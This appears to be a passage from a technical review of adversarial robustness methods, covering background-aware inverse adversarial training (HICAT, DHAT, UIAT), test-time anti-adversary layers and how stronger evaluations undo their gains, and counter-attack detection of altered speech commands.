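Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* that inverse adversarial changes often make a network more confident by strengthening an image's background instead of the object. If so, a network trained to match its predictions on the changed images will learn to depend on backgrounds.

They used Grad-CAM, which marks the areas of an image that most influence the network's answer, and measured how far these areas overlapped with the background. The overlap grew with the size of the inverse changes, and it grew much more in a network trained with UIAT than in one trained with ordinary adversarial training.

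This evidence is suggestive but indirect, because a Grad-CAM map shows influence only roughly and can shift without any change in the label. Moayeri and colleagues measure reliance more directly by putting objects on new backgrounds. Luo and colleagues do not run such a test on their method.

Backgrounds can also be useful evidence. Luo and colleagues removed the backgrounds from 50 images in each ImageNet class and measured the change in accuracy. Accuracy fell a lot for some classes, but for others it barely fell or even rose. With so few images per class, some of the small improvements are probably due to chance, but the large losses show that removing every background would be a mistake.

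#### Subtracting the background

An earlier method from the same group, DHAT (*Towards Adversarial Robustness via Debiased High-Confidence Logit Alignment*, 2024), treats every background as harmful. It isolates the background of the inverse example, runs the network on that alone, and subtracts the resulting raw scores from those for the whole inverse example. The network then learns to match its predictions for the adversarial example to the corrected scores.

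The 2026 method, HICAT, subtracts only part of them:

$$z^{*}=z-w\,z_{B},\qquad w=\frac{1-g(x)}{2}$$

z and z_B are the scores for the inverse example and its background, respectively. A small network g estimates whether the background helps (values near 1) or misleads (values near −1), so w lies between 0 and 1. DHAT always uses w = 1.

Suppose "duck" scores 3 points more than "goose" on the inverse version of a photograph, and 2 points more on the water alone. With only these two labels, the uncorrected target is 95% duck. DHAT subtracts the full 2 points, which lowers the target to 73% duck. If g is 0.5, HICAT subtracts a quarter of the 2 points, which lowers the target to 92% duck.

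Both methods also push the scores for the whole image and its background in different directions. HICAT does this most strongly when g is near zero and the background's role is unclear.

#### How HICAT decides whether a background helps

Before adversarial training begins, Luo and colleagues replace the object in each of a sample of training images with random noise. An already trained network then gives the correct label a probability P(x) for the whole image and P(x′) for the background alone. The difference d = P(x) − P(x′) leads to a score that g learns to predict. Their formula simplifies to

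$$b(x)=\frac{d}{|d|+\xi}$$

where ξ is a constant that prevents division by zero. If ξ is very small, as this purpose suggests, the score is close to 1 whenever the whole image gives the higher probability and close to −1 whenever the background does. It says almost nothing about the size of the difference.

The score singles out only backgrounds from which the network is more confident alone than from the whole image, so it misses other backgrounds that the network relies on too much. If the network recognises an image with 90% confidence as a whole and 85% from the background alone, it hardly needs the object, yet the score is close to 1 and HICAT treats the background as helpful. An image with 90% confidence as a whole and 10% from the background alone gets nearly the same score.

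#### Results

Luo and colleagues trained a larger network, WRN-28-10, with each method. AWP is a form of adversarial training that also makes small harmful changes to the network's parameters. The table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack, both in per cent. The attack budget is 8/255 on the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on ImageNet.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
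|---|---|---|---|
| AWP | 82.67 / 51.90 | 57.94 / 28.90 | 64.25 / 40.02 |
| UIAT | 82.94 / 52.17 | 57.65 / 29.03 | 62.64 / 40.18 |
| DHAT | 83.95 / 53.10 | 59.14 / 30.17 | 65.90 / 41.70 |
| HICAT | 85.92 / 54.56 | 62.38 / 31.24 | 67.12 / 42.85 |

HICAT is two to three points more robust than UIAT on all three datasets and has higher clean accuracy. It also generalises better. Under a ten-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 2.86 points higher on training images than on test images, compared with 7.92 points for UIAT. Training took about 3% longer, not counting a short preparation of the estimator.

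UIAT is at most 0.3 points more robust than AWP here, and its clean accuracy is lower on two of the three datasets. The training schedule may be partly responsible, because Luo and colleagues used the same one for every method, and it differs from the one Dong and colleagues chose for UIAT. In the original experiments, UIAT reached 85.01% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a smaller network, compared with 82.94% in this table. HICAT's lead could therefore shrink if each method were trained with its own best schedule.

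Adjusting how much background to subtract improved robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. When Luo and colleagues set g to zero for every image, so that the method always subtracted half, robust accuracy was 52.99%, about the same as with DHAT. Using one average score per class raised it to 53.73%, and using a separate score for each image raised it to 54.56%. With better object outlines from SAM, a large model built to separate objects from their surroundings, it reached 56.10%.

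The strongest evidence of a problem with UIAT comes from larger inverse changes. All the methods did best with an inverse budget of about 4/255. At 16/255, UIAT's accuracy fell to about 40.5%, while HICAT stayed above 52% under AutoAttack. Overconfident targets alone would make UIAT resemble ordinary adversarial training, which shouldn't reduce accuracy this much. Luo and colleagues attribute the drop to stronger background textures, which would fit the results, but subtracting the background's scores also makes the targets less confident in general. A control could subtract the scores of a random part of the image instead. If that worked equally well, the background would not be the explanation.

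### Changing each input at test time

A developer can also use inverse changes without any training. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, place an extra step, the anti-adversary layer, in front of a finished classifier. It works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the incoming image and note the label ŷ that it predicts.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for ŷ, and move every pixel by 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that lowers this loss.
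3. Repeat the move once from the new point.
4. Return the classifier's answer for the changed image.

The layer has no access to the correct label, so it raises confidence in whatever the classifier already predicts. Two moves can change a pixel by 0.30, almost ten times the attacker's usual budget of 8/255.

On CIFAR-10, the layer raised the accuracy of five adversarially trained networks under AutoAttack by 19 to 21 points, with almost no change in clean accuracy. The best of them, trained with AWP, went from 60.53% to 79.21%. The layer also raised an ordinary network's accuracy from 4.8% to 72.7% under NES, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the classifier's scores.

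#### Why the label stays wrong

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) object that the layer cannot correct a mistake. If an attack has already changed the predicted label, the layer makes the classifier more confident in the wrong label.

The linear classifier from the first section, with weights 1 and 0.5, shows this. Suppose an attacker has pushed an input with the correct label +1 to a score of −0.1. The classifier predicts −1, so the layer lowers each feature by 0.30, and the score drops by 0.45 to −0.55. An input with a score of 0.1 would rise to 0.55. No score changes sign, so the decision boundary stays where it was.

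In a neural network, a large step can occasionally change the label by accident. Croce and colleagues found that this was rare and that it stopped when they made the steps smaller.

The layer does make attacks harder, because the classifier becomes highly confident on almost every input. This masks its gradients and makes its scores less informative, as with the overconfident text classifiers.

Alfarra and colleagues' results contain one of the usual warning signs. Before they added the layer to a network trained with MART, the most effective white-box attack in AutoAttack left 56.8% accuracy and the black-box Square attack left 64.9%. With the layer, the figures were 80.5% and 78.0%, so Square had become the stronger attack despite using less information.

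#### A stronger evaluation

Croce and colleagues retested the AWP network with two attacks that avoid the problem. One, RayS, uses only the predicted label, so changes in confidence don't affect it. The other generates adversarial examples on the network without the layer and then tries them on the network with it.

| Attack | Without the layer | With the layer |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, in the original study | 60.5% | 79.2% |
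| RayS, 10,000 queries | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Examples generated without the layer | 63.7% | 63.7% |

The gain of almost 19 points disappears. Robust accuracy with the layer is at most about 60.5%, because the AutoAttack examples that fool the network without the layer also fool it with the layer.

Alfarra and colleagues had acknowledged this last point. They present the network's robustness without the layer as the worst case for the layer, and argue that an attacker with full knowledge is the least realistic, since commercial services usually hide their models. They also prove that SimBA, a simple black-box attack, needs more queries when the layer is present, though the proof assumes that the layer moves the input along the direction the attack is trying.

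The RayS result weakens this argument for the method, because RayS needs no knowledge of the model. Alfarra and colleagues also tried attacks that see only labels, but accuracy under these attacks was 86.0% with or without the layer, close to the clean accuracy of 88.0%. Croce and colleagues suspect that these attacks were misapplied or too short. The layer may still slow down an attacker who relies on confidence scores and can send few queries, but it makes each answer about eight times slower to compute.

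Changing the input in a way that can alter the predicted label is not enough either. Another defence in the same study raises the loss for all labels together, in the hope that wrong predictions will change more easily than right ones. It lowered the robust accuracy of a strong network from 63.0% to 61.0%. Croce and colleagues examined nine defences that adjust the input or the model at test time, and none was significantly better than a good network without them.

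### Detecting altered speech with a counter-attack

A counter-attack can also test whether someone has altered a recording. Worzyk, Niewerth and Kramer (2020), in *Adversarials−1 in Speech Recognition*, attack every incoming recording and measure how much the attack has to change it. If the recording was already adversarial, they call the counter-attacked recording an "adversarial⁻¹". It is an inverse adversarial example in the sense used here only when the counter-attack aims at the word the speaker really said.

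Worzyk and colleagues tested the idea on DeepSpeech, an open-source speech recogniser, with ten short commands such as "left", "stop" and "yes". Two published attacks changed 175 recordings of each word into each of the other nine. One was a white-box attack by Carlini and Wagner, and the other was a black-box attack by Alzantot and others that uses random changes. Worzyk and colleagues then attacked some of the altered recordings again.

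For each counter-attack, they computed six distances between the recording before and after, three on the waveform and three on the features that DeepSpeech extracts from it. They then used a decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests, to classify the incoming recording as altered or unaltered based on these distances. The table shows the share of each kind of recording that the tree classified correctly.

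| Attack on the recording | Counter-attack | Unaltered recordings | Altered recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzantot | Alzantot | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Alzantot | Carlini–Wagner | 99.9% | 97.7% |
| Carlini–Wagner | Alzantot | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Carlini–Wagner | Carlini–Wagner | 94.2% | 100.0% |

Alzantot's attack is the better counter-attack, whichever attack came first.

Restoring the original word was much harder. Worzyk and colleagues ran ten counter-attacks towards each of the ten words, used the distances to guess the original word each time, and took the most common guess. When the counter-attack aimed at the original word, the guess was usually right (94.8% of the time for recordings of "left"). When it aimed at another word, the guesses were close to random. The most common guess was right for 67.6% of altered recordings with a method that compares each case with its ten nearest neighbours,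 but for only 33.6% with a decision tree. A voice assistant that used the better method would still act on the wrong command for about a third of altered recordings, so asking the user to repeat the command would be safer.

The detection figures are impressive, but the test was easy. Worzyk and colleagues trained and tested the detectors on the same two attacks. They also split the data at random after making many altered versions of each recording, so versions of one recording could appear in both the training and the test data.

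Real attacks would also be much rarer than in this test. If one command in 10,000 were adversarial, a detector that wrongly flagged 0.2% of ordinary commands would raise about 20 false alarms for every real attack.

Worzyk and colleagues report no attack designed to fool both the detector and the recogniser. An attacker could attempt this by making several altered versions of a command, running the same counter-attack on each, and sending the one whose distances look most like those of an ordinary recording. Croce and colleagues' results for AID-purifier, an image defence built around a similar detector, show how much such an attack can change the measured robustness. AID-purifier changes each image until its detector classifies it as unaltered. With the defence added, a network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 appeared to rise from 49.3% to 56.0% when the attack ignored the defence, but fell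 to 43.8% when the attack took it into account.
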